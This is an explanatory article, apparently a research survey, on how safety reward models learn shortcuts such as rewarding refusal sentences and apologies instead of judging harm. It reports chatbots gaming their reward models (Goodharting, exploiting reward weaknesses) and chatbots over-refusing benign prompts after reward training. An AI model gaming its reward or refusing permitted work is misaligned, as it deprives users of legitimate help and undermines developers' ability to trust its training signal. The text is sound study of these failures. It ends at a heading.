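# Shortcut learning in safety reward models trained on model-generated response pairs

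## How safety reward models learn from model-generated pairs

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a chatbot's response to a prompt. Developers use one late in training, when the chatbot can already hold a conversation, to change which answers it tends to give. The chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although language models now supply a good part of the feedback. It is still used, including by NVIDIA for the chat training in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

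A safety reward model should give more harmful responses lower scores. Harmfulness here means whether the content of a response would enable or cause harm, given the prompt. Developers train the model on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Human-labelled pairs are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have language models write both responses. These are called model-generated pairs, and the model that wrote a response is its generator.

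When language models write safe responses, they tend to apologise and include a refusal sentence, in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A reward model can learn to score those phrases and largely ignore whether the response is harmful. Such a rule is a shortcut. It works on the training pairs because of how they were generated, but fails when a harmful response contains the phrases or a safe one lacks them.

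### The Bradley-Terry loss

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $r_\psi(x,y)$ for the number that the reward model gives to response $y$. The subscript $\psi$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that the first response is the preferred one:

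$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the gap between the two numbers matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. Training adjusts $\psi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss that Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, give in their account of reward models:

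$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\psi(x,y_c) - r_\psi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. A pair with equal scores has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The loss shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way by 6 points has a loss of about 6. The usual test of a reward model is a simpler measure, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

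The reward model is usually a converted chatbot. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a layer that outputs one number replaces the layer that predicts the next word. The new layer computes that number from the model's internal state at the last token of the response.

The loss reflects harm only through the labels that mark one response in each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, so a model can also lower the loss by using any other feature that correlates with those labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same problem even though it doesn't train a separate reward model, because it applies a loss of the same form to the chatbot's own probabilities. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a typical safety pair for DPO, in which the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response is harmful content.

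### Reward models, guard classifiers and judges

Two other kinds of system also score safety, and much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from them.

| System | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and a response | A number, meaningful only next to other numbers | Preference pairs |
| Guard classifier | A prompt, or a prompt and a response | A label such as "safe" or "unsafe" | Single examples with labels |
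| Language-model judge | Written instructions, a prompt, and one or two responses | A verdict on which response is safer, or whether one is safe | General language-model training, with no safety-scoring data required |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard classifier for which the Qwen Team collected more than 1.19 million labelled samples, about 59% of them responses and the rest prompts. The classifier labels each sample "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and for responses it also states whether the response is a refusal. Aligned models rarely write unsafe responses, so the team had to get many of them from base models, which have had no safety training. Guard data can therefore carry traces of how they were made, just as preference pairs can.

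A guard gives a mildly bad response and a terrible one the same label, whereas a reward model has to rank them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) asked several models to pick the less severe of two violations. The one model trained explicitly on this ranking task did best by a wide margin, although two of the three test sets used the same kind of pairing method as its training data. A finding about guards is therefore a reason to suspect something similar in reward models, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement on a reward model.

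In practice the categories overlap. In Safe RLHF, which *BSO* (2026) summarises, a separate "cost model" scores harm while the ordinary reward model scores helpfulness. NVIDIA's generative reward model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), reads two responses together and writes out its reasoning before giving each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. This is a judge's format, but NVIDIA trained the model on preference data and used its scores as the reward. The model was trained to give scores and a ranking close to the recorded ones, so the Bradley-Terry arithmetic below does not apply to it exactly.

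### Ways of making the pairs

The most direct method is to have an aligned model write the safe response and an uncensored model, one modified not to refuse, write the harmful one. Liu and colleagues did this for 284 harmful prompts in RM-Bench, which is a test for reward models, not a training set. GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, all of which had to be refusals, and an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the rejected ones. For other prompts, they generally took both responses from one model, since a difference between generators lets a reward model identify the chosen response by its style. They presumably made an exception for the harmful prompts because GPT-4o would not readily write the harmful responses. For another 157 prompts that only sound dangerous, such as one about killing an enemy in a video game, the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is a refusal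 from an over-cautious GPT-4o.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a production version that mixes generators more. For each harmful prompt, NVIDIA gathered candidate responses from five open models. It got unsafe candidates by using jailbreak templates, which trick a model into complying, or by prompting plainly and using a classifier to pick out harmful outputs. It got safe candidates by adding instructions that steer the model towards a suitable refusal. NVIDIA then drew one safe and one unsafe candidate at random, so the same model can supply safe or unsafe responses, though the instructions behind the two still differ. It also added harmless prompts for which a needless refusal is the rejected response, so refusals are not always preferred. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this safety data and could have inherited any artifacts in it, meaning features that predict the label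 because of how the data were made.

Another method instructs one model to write both responses. For *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) took about 40,000 conversations and inserted a short description of the assistant in parentheses just before its turn. One version called the assistant harmless and the other harmful, using wording from 16 contrasting phrase pairs. They automatically labeled the response to the "harmless" version as chosen, without checking it. They wanted the two instructions to look as alike as possible so that the responses would differ in harm and little else. That is the right aim, but similar instructions do not guarantee similar prose. In their own example, the chosen response begins by calling the request a bad idea, and the rejected one opens with "By all means, please do".

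Puri and Prakash also had the model write harmful and sound advice in separate passes, matched for length and hedging, because a model that writes both at once may exaggerate the contrast and leave stylistic cues for a reward model to exploit.

The remaining recipe leaves the writing alone and automates the labelling. In Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, the generator was a chatbot already fine-tuned on its own corrected answers. It produced two samples for each harmful prompt, and a second language model then read both with a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" and chose between options A and B. This gave 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team at Anthropic mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The labels were probabilities and not plain verdicts. If the labelling model puts probability $p$ on response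 A, the loss for that pair becomes

$$-\,p \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\ln \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. It is smallest at $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so an unsure label asks for only a small gap.

Two samples from one model on the same prompt are often about equally harmful, which makes the label mostly noise. Yang and colleagues give an example where both samples go along with an unethical request, yet the labelling model still prefers one of them, 58% to 42%. Instructed pairs avoid much of this noise. Human raters found chatbots trained on instructed pairs more harmless than chatbots trained on AI-labelled pairs. The average ratings were 5.62 and 3.38 when a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, but the gap narrowed to 4.71 and 4.29 with a 30-billion-parameter model.

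The drawback of these cleaner labels is that they record how a developer produced each response, so every trace of the production process predicts the label. When one model instead writes both samples under the same prompt, a stock phrase can predict the label only if it correlates with real differences in harm or if the labelling model is biased toward it.

### A refusal sentence in 1,000 pairs

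A small invented dataset shows how strong the pull of a phrase can be. Take 1,000 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response. A refusal sentence appears in 90% of the safe responses and 2% of the harmful ones, independently of each other. The expected counts are:

| Refusal sentence appears in | Pairs | Ranking by that feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| The safe response only | 882 | Correct |
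| The harmful response only | 2 | Wrong |
| Both | 18 | Tie |
| Neither | 98 | Tie |

Suppose the reward is $w$ if a response contains a refusal sentence and 0 if it does not. If we count the 116 ties as half right, this reward ranks $882 + 58 = 940$ pairs correctly, or 94%. On most benchmarks, a safety reward model with that accuracy would look good.

The best value of $w$ depends only on the untied pairs, because each tied pair adds a loss of $\ln 2$ whatever $w$ is. The refusal sentence is in the safe response in 882 of the 884 untied pairs, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = 882/884$. That gives $w = \ln(882/2) = \ln 441$, or about 6.1. Without learning anything about harm, the model reduces its average loss from 0.69 to about 0.095.

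The same reward model could also have a second feature that measures harmlessness perfectly, with its weight still at zero. Each pair would push that weight upwards with a strength equal to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong answer. At the start of training, this probability is one half for every pair, so the total push is 500. Once the refusal weight has reached 6.1, the 882 easy pairs contribute about 2 in total, the 2 reversed pairs another 2, and the ties 58. The total push is then 62, about an eighth of its initial value.

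A reward model that measured harm perfectly would rank all 1,000 pairs correctly and reach a lower loss than one that relied on the shortcut, and enough training might produce such a model. Real reward models also start from language models that have already learned a good deal about harm. One of the two strong open reward models that Puri and Prakash examined scored the sound advice higher in all 799 of their test pairs, where length and hedging did not indicate the right answer.

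The same experiment shows that a small amount of further training can weaken a reward model's ability to tell sound advice from harmful advice. As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned the model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from none, and the average gap between its scores for sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3. They attribute the smaller gap to narrow fine-tuning in general, because training on other kinds of pairs also reduced it.

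### What happens when a chatbot is trained on the score

A reward model that is right 94% of the time would do little damage if developers only used it to rank existing responses. RLHF, however, trains the chatbot to score higher, which moves its responses towards whatever the score actually measures.

Developers normally penalize the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. In the standard form, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the ideal outcome of training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales. With the refusal reward of $\ln 441$ and $\beta = 1$, the odds of a refusal sentence go up by a factor of 441, so a chatbot that used one in 1% of its responses would end up using one in 82%. A weaker penalty raises this figure. The reward is the same whether the prompt was dangerous or innocent, even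 if the chatbot writes the refusal sentence and then supplies the instructions anyway.

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that chatbots trained for too long against their reward model could become overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. The chatbots could also add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to such prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one of these models clearly said no, then assured the user that they were worthy exactly as they are. Bai and colleagues called this Goodharting, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

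This result is old, comes from models of at most 52 billion parameters, and is based on reading samples. The paper does not count the stock phrases or trace them to any feature inside the reward model. One labelling principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give, so the labels may have favoured warmth. A shortcut would explain the phrases well, but so would a reward model that had accurately learned slightly wrong labels.

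The remedies that seemed to help all changed the labels. The team reworded the principles to discourage accusatory answers, used 16 principles instead of one, and replaced all-or-nothing labels with probabilities. When the labelling model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the team clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula above, a label of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only $\ln 1.5$, about 0.4, whereas the refusal sentence in the example added 6.1. Clamping limits how much any phrase can add to the reward, but it doesn't determine whether the reward model learns to detect the phrase or the harm.

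A chatbot can also learn to refuse too often when its reward model has not learned a shortcut. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot against a reward model built only from AI-labelled comparisons about what is good for humanity. The chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps. A second chatbot did not become evasive when its reward model had also learned from an equal number of human-labelled helpfulness comparisons. Kundu and colleagues suspect that the missing helpfulness data was the main cause of the first chatbot's evasiveness.

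The Qwen Team got a more extreme result when it used its guard classifier as the whole reward. The refusal rate of a 4-billion-parameter chatbot, answering without a reasoning step, rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that rate covers the whole test set, in which 210 of 2,210 prompts were benign, the chatbot must have refused well over half of the benign ones. The guard was correct to rate refusals as safe, but the reward left out helpfulness. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while a separate guard still rated 98.1% of the responses safe. A rise in refusals is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut by itself, since a reward that correctly measures harm and nothing else will also increase refusals.

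In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that larger chatbots increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model during RLHF, especially when the reward model is smaller or weaker than the chatbot. This finding concerns chat training in general, not safety data in particular. Generative reward models that reason before scoring reduced the problem but still had substantial failures, so NVIDIA trained a larger reward model on more data.

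## When a cue is a shortcut and when it is evidence of harm

Over-refusal alone does not show that a reward model has learned a shortcut. What would show it depends on what counts as a shortcut.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and legitimate evidence

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned only where the shapes appeared.

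"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sorts decision rules by the data on which they work. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new data from the same source. A shortcut works on both but fails on data from a different source, while the intended rule works on all three. A developer who generates 10,000 preference pairs and holds back 1,000 for testing therefore can't use those 1,000 to detect a shortcut, because any artifact in the training pairs is in the test pairs too.

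An artifact is a feature of a dataset that predicts the label because of how the data was made. A shortcut is a decision rule in a trained model that relies on an artifact and fails where the artifact and the true label disagree. A dataset can contain many artifacts that a particular model ignores. Legitimate evidence is a feature that bears on harmfulness, such as the quantities in a recipe for explosives. Removing only the quantities reduces the harm the response can do.

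Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, to include rules that rely on natural correlations, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. In safety data, the correlation between refusals and harmless content is partly natural. Developers create some of it by pairing refusals with harmful answers, but a model that refuses also usually does withhold the information.

They also say the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Giving points for apologies is a mistake if a developer wants a reward model to measure harmfulness, but not if the developer wants every refusal to contain an apology.

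### Four properties that "safe" runs together

People call a response safe when its content is harmless, when it refuses, when it is polite, or when it suits the prompt. These properties often occur together in training data, but any of them can occur without the others. In the table below, the baseball refusal is a real output reported in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), the car-theft answer follows a policy described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), and the other three examples are invented.

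| Request and response | Harmless content | Refusal | Polite | Suits the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware: "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", then working code | No | In words only | Yes | No |
| Diabetes: a warm, sympathetic note advising the user to stop taking insulin | No | No | Yes | No |
| The capital of France: "Paris, obviously" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| How to steal a base in baseball: "I am sorry, but I can't assist with that request" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
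| How car thieves operate: a broad overview of well-known methods | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A reward model for harmfulness should score replies using the first column alone. If it rewards refusal sentences, it may score the malware reply above a harmless answer with no refusal. If it rewards courtesy, it may score the insulin advice above a curt but correct reply.

The baseball refusal is a different kind of error. Its content does no harm, and neither would an explanation of base-stealing, so a pure harmfulness score should rate the two about equally. Ranking the explanation higher is a job for a helpfulness score, or for a label that covers both. (A refusal can have terrible consequences if the user is asking how to help a choking child, but that failure belongs in the last column, since the content itself causes nothing.)

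The wording of chatbot refusals also changes over time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 chatbots and coded what each response did separately from how it was worded. They judged the action by what the response delivered, because chatbots often announce a refusal and then answer, or the reverse. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals containing an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to 0–4% by early 2026, although the models still refused. A reward model that learned from the older responses to identify refusals by "I'm sorry" would miss most of the newer ones, even if no one tried to fool it.

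*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) names two more awkward cases. In "pseudo-compliance", a response opens like a harmful answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", but contains nothing a malicious user could use. In a "soft refusal", the chatbot steers to a safe answer without saying no. A harmfulness score should rate both as safe, even though neither contains a refusal sentence and the first looks like compliance.

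### The argument in four premises

To claim that a reward model has learned a shortcut, one has to establish four things:

1. The cue predicts the label in the training data.
2. The cue does not settle whether a response is harmful.
3. The trained model's score depends on the cue.
4. The dependence persists where the cue and the harm come apart.

Counting is enough to show that a cue predicts the label. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted refusals in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guard classifiers. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". For preference pairs, the useful count includes only pairs in which exactly one response has the cue.

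No experiment on the model can establish whether the cue determines whether a response is harmful, because that depends on what makes a response harmful. A refusal sentence does not determine this, since the malware reply is harmful despite having one and the car-theft answer is harmless without one. Less obvious cues, such as numbered steps, are harder to judge because clear steps can make dangerous instructions easier to follow.

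To show that the score depends on the cue, an experimenter has to change only the cue, for example by adding a refusal sentence to a response. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test if the edit should not affect the label, and a sensitivity test if a minimal edit should flip it. An invariance test also needs a control, because any added sentence might change the score. Feng and colleagues added refusal sentences to the start of harmful responses and tested the edited responses on WildGuard, a guard classifier trained on WildGuardMix. For 37.72% of the harmful responses in the test set, at least one of three refusal sentences changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.71%.

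A reward model can depend on a cue without using it as a shortcut. Suppose that a refusal sentence raises a response's score by half a point, while harmful instructions lower it by six. The refusal sentence will almost never change which response scores higher, and it may even be a sensible tie-breaker when the rest of the text is hard to judge. During RLHF, the half point would make refusal sentences more common, but it wouldn't offset the penalty for harmful instructions. Showing that the cue is a shortcut therefore requires examples in which it favors the worse response and the model misranks the pair because of it.

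A model can fail on examples that contain a cue for reasons other than the cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. NLI models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The HANS test set contains examples where that guess is wrong, and RoBERTa-large got only 56.2% of them right. The same model got 93.6% right on ordinary examples where word overlap was similarly high and the guess was also wrong. Much of its trouble with HANS may therefore have come from unusual grammar rather than word overlap.

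A reward model could fail on refusals followed by malware for a similar reason, since such responses are rare in training and it may misjudge them for reasons largely unrelated to the refusal. This explanation fits WildGuard's results less well, because the control sentences also produced odd responses but barely affected its verdicts. Those results are good evidence for all four premises in one guard classifier, but a reward model would need separate evidence.

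### Is every informative feature spurious?

Some researchers would skip the question of whether a cue settles harmfulness. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually signals praise, but a competent reader knows about sarcasm and negation and would not decide on that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if, for a two-way label $y$ and every feature $x_i$,

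$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

so that all the information lies in how features combine. An artifact, on their definition, is any feature whose observed rate differs significantly from this.

They also give a simple model of how artifacts arise. Imagine that a word is equally common with both labels, but that whoever builds the dataset discards examples combining the word with label 0 with probability $r$. All the examples with label 1 survive, and a share $1-r$ of the others, so among the examples that contain the word, the proportion with label 1 becomes

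$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

This is 50% when $r = 0$ and 99% when $r = 0.99$. Collecting more data in the same way does not lower it. The model fits safety data rather well. For example, a developer who filters out anything resembling a refusal when collecting harmful responses is discarding examples in this way.

To detect an artifact, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed proportion $\hat p$ among $n$ occurrences with the expected proportion $p_0$:

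$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the refusal sentence was in the safe response in 882 of 884 untied pairs, which gives a $z$ of about 30. A $z$ of about 5 would be significant even after a strict correction for testing tens of thousands of words at once. The test can also detect much weaker correlations if the feature is common. In SNLI, a large NLI dataset, it flagged ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". Models seem to learn such correlations. When a model trained on SNLI was given a single word as input, it assigned entailment a probability that was on average 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated with it.

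Eisenstein (2022) replied in *Informativeness and Invariance* that these correlations are not all alike. If reviewers like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive review. Another group of reviewers might dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "film" also leaves the review positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative.

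He built a toy grammar to show that a word can predict the label without affecting it, or the reverse. Each sentence has a subject, a linking phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective, and only the last two determine the sentiment. If "pizza" appears more often in positive reviews, it predicts the label, even though swapping it for "sushi" never changes the label. The grammar can also make "was" and "wasn't" equally common in positive and negative reviews, and do the same for good and bad adjectives. Then no single word predicts the label, yet inserting a "not" still reverses the sentiment. A correlation must be informative to be spurious in the causal sense, but not every informative correlation is spurious, and telling which ones are requires knowledge of the subject matter.

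In safety data, an apology is a shortcut like "pizza", because deleting it leaves the harm unchanged. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are evidence of harm, just as "amazing" is evidence of positive sentiment. Both the apology and the instructions predict the label. A developer could sensibly balance the data so that apologies appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses, but balancing the nerve-agent instructions in the same way would remove what the reward model should learn.

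Gardner and colleagues argue mostly about single words, where their case is stronger. "Detonator" appears in both bomb recipes and museum guides, and a reward model should not mark down the museum guide. They concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary, and the disagreement matters most for safety on this point. Their test is a good way to find candidate artifacts, but deciding whether a candidate is a word, a habit of phrasing or the harm itself still takes Eisenstein's kind of judgement.

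### Refusing is often what makes a response safe

The most serious objection to calling refusal sentences a shortcut is that, unlike "pizza", they can affect whether a response is harmful. When someone asks for a bomb recipe, the chatbot's refusal is the reason the response contains no recipe. Chatbots write one word at a time, and earlier work cited by Feng and colleagues found that a short refusal at the start can redirect the rest of the response. A reward model that gives credit for refusals would then be giving credit for what made the response harmless.

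Joshi and colleagues provide the tools for assessing this. They describe a feature $X = x$ by two probabilities, where $Y(\cdot)$ means the label an example would have had if the feature had been different:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x, Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x, Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that changing a feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary but not sufficient for a label. A model should use it, and relying on it causes errors only when the model neglects the surrounding words.

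A refusal sentence has almost no sufficiency, because adding one to working malware leaves the malware working. Its necessity depends on the edit. Deleting "I can't help with that" from a one-line refusal leaves an empty response, which is harmless, so the refusal wasn't necessary. But Joshi and colleagues define the change as replacement by something else that fits the context. After a request for malware, the replacement might be the malware itself, in which case the refusal was necessary.

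The objection confuses the sentence with the decision to withhold dangerous content. Withholding the content makes a response harmless, whether or not the chatbot announces it. The sentence is a sign that the chatbot probably withheld it. The sentence can also influence what the chatbot writes next, but a reward model scores the finished response, which either contains the malware or doesn't. It is reasonable for the reward model to treat the sentence as weak evidence, but treating it as decisive when the code is there to read is a shortcut.

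A classifier can recognise a refusal without treating it as proof that the response is harmless. In seven guard classifiers, Feng and colleagues found and suppressed a small set of internal components linked to this shortcut. The classifiers then missed an average of 3.44% of harmful responses that began with a refusal sentence, down from 16.39%, while their F1 score for recognising real refusals changed by at most 2.11%.

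Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether chatbots need refusal sentences in their training data to behave safely. They split the safe responses in a fine-tuning dataset into a refusal sentence and the reasons that followed it, then trained chatbots on both parts or on the reasons alone. When trained on both, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the prompts in each of two harmful sets, but with only 39% and 41% of the prompts in two harmless sets that sounded dangerous, refusing, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on the reasons alone, it complied with 71% and 60% of the harmless prompts, and with 2% and 6% of the harmful ones. Mistral-7B improved similarly, with a slightly larger loss of safety. So the refusal sentence was mostly, though perhaps not entirely, unnecessary. These results come from chatbots trained on 256 safety examples each, and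 a reward model might respond differently.

For some prompts, the words of a refusal also convey the safety information. If a user asks whether it is fine to mix two cleaning products that together produce a toxic gas, the answer they need is "no", so a reward model that ignored every negative answer would be no better than one that rewarded all of them.

### An apology as part of the label

OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards show how an apology can be a legitimate target. For requests such as criminal advice, Mu and colleagues specified a "hard refusal", with a short apology, a statement that the model can't comply, and little else. Such a refusal gets a 7 on their seven-point scale. Each flaw, such as a judgemental remark, lowers the score by a point, and a response with disallowed content gets a 1. A reward model that scored an apologetic refusal above a blunt one would be following this policy.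 It would have learned a shortcut only if the apology could make up for disallowed content.

Their method keeps these properties apart. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologises, whether it is judgemental and whether it contains disallowed content. The probabilities of "yes" become features $\phi_i$, and a weighted sum of them is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

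$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to model-generated responses. Each prompt that called for a refusal typically had one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with disallowed content. Because the set included flawed refusals, a response could not earn the top rank just by refusing. The standard types did not include a refusal followed by disallowed content, so ranking such a response correctly depends on the disallowed-content features outweighing the credit for politeness.

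The comparison system was an ordinary reward model trained partly on human safety labels. Annotators rated four responses per prompt, which they could sample from a language model. For prompts that the chatbot should answer, only a third of the data included a refusal as a bad example, so the dataset as a whole had three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. Although the safety data made up 1% of the reward model's training data, the chatbot trained against this reward model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation.

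The team found that the reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. For every harmless request in the data, they added a refusal as a bad example, then retrained. The chatbot no longer refused everything, but in the main human evaluation it still refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the chatbot trained with rules.

This result comes from an actual reward model and partly supports the argument. Refusals predicted high ratings in training, and the model kept rewarding them where they were wrong. But the team compared whole responses, so the result doesn't show whether the model responded to the apology, the statement of inability or the brevity. All of these refusals were also harmless, so the failure was in judging whether a refusal suited the prompt.

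### Scoring what the response contains

In 2025 OpenAI switched to a training method it calls safe-completions, which it used for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues explain the change with a question about the electrical current needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. The earlier model o3 had learned to judge the request, even though the danger lay in the answer, so it answered the question in full when it was neutrally worded and refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

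For safe-completions, one model scores how far a response complies with the safety policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Severe violations get $s = 0$ and no reward. A bare refusal gets $s = 1$ but a low $h$, so its reward is small. A response that withholds the dangerous details and offers a useful alternative can score well on both, with or without a refusal sentence. GPT-5's answer to the firework question began with an apology and a refusal, then pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. The policy still calls for a courteous refusal when the prompt states an intention to hurt people, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

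In a comparison of two otherwise matched models, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. A chatbot can evidently rely less on refusing without becoming less safe.

The formula defines a better target, but the model producing $s$ may not measure harm. If it learned its scores from refusals paired with harmful answers, it might still rely on the refusal sentence. Multiplying by helpfulness would then make this problem worse, because a polite refusal followed by complete instructions would get a high $s$ for the refusal and a high $h$ for the instructions, and so receive close to the maximum reward.

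## Words and formats that separate safe from harmful responses

Before training a reward model, developers can look for artifacts by counting how often certain features occur in chosen and rejected responses. They use features that a short program can check, such as whether a response contains "sorry" or exceeds 300 words.

### Odds ratios and reward weights

In the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the counts by response are:

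| | With a refusal sentence | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen (safe) | 900 | 100 |
| Rejected (harmful) | 20 | 980 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds of a refusal sentence are 900/100, or 9, for a chosen response and 20/980, or 1/49, for a rejected one. Dividing 9 by 1/49 gives an odds ratio of 441. In general, if $a$ chosen responses have a feature and $b$ lack it, while $c$ rejected responses have it and $d$ lack it,

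$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both groups.

The best reward weight for the refusal sentence was also $\ln 441$. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) write the Bradley-Terry model so that the gap between two rewards equals the log odds that the first response wins. The weight is therefore the log odds $\ln(882/2)$, since 882 pairs have the sentence only in the chosen response and 2 have it only in the rejected one. This equals the logarithm of the odds ratio because the example makes the sentence occur independently in the two responses.

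Real responses to the same prompt often share features, and then counting by response and counting by pair give different results. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, both responses contain a list in 400 and neither does in another 400. In 160 pairs only the rejected response contains a list, and in the remaining 40 only the chosen response does. Counting by response gives an odds ratio of about 1.6 in favour of rejection. Counting by pair gives 160/40, or 4. The reward weight depends on the ratio by pair, so an audit of preference data should count pairs.

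Wrong labels also shrink the ratio. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels in the refusal example would change the pair counts to 618 and 266, lowering the ratio from 441 to 2.3 and the best weight from 6.1 to 0.84. The model would still prefer the refusal every time. Similarly, when Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four real preference datasets, their reward models became much less confident but kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

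### Precision and significance

Precision is the share of responses with a feature that carry a given label. In the example, 900 of the 920 responses with a refusal sentence are labeled "chosen", a precision of 98%. Precision means little without the base rate. If three quarters of all responses are rejected, a feature with 75% precision for rejection doesn't help predict the label.

Both measures are unreliable for rare features. A phrase that appears in three chosen responses and no rejected ones has perfect precision, possibly by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if the labels were shuffled at random. It serves the same purpose as the $z$ statistic used earlier but remains accurate when counts are small.

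Testing many features creates another problem. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure deals with this by sorting the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and finding the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It accepts the features up to that rank. With $\alpha = 0.05$, on average no more than about 5% of the accepted features should be false alarms.

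### How UNMASK proposes and checks features

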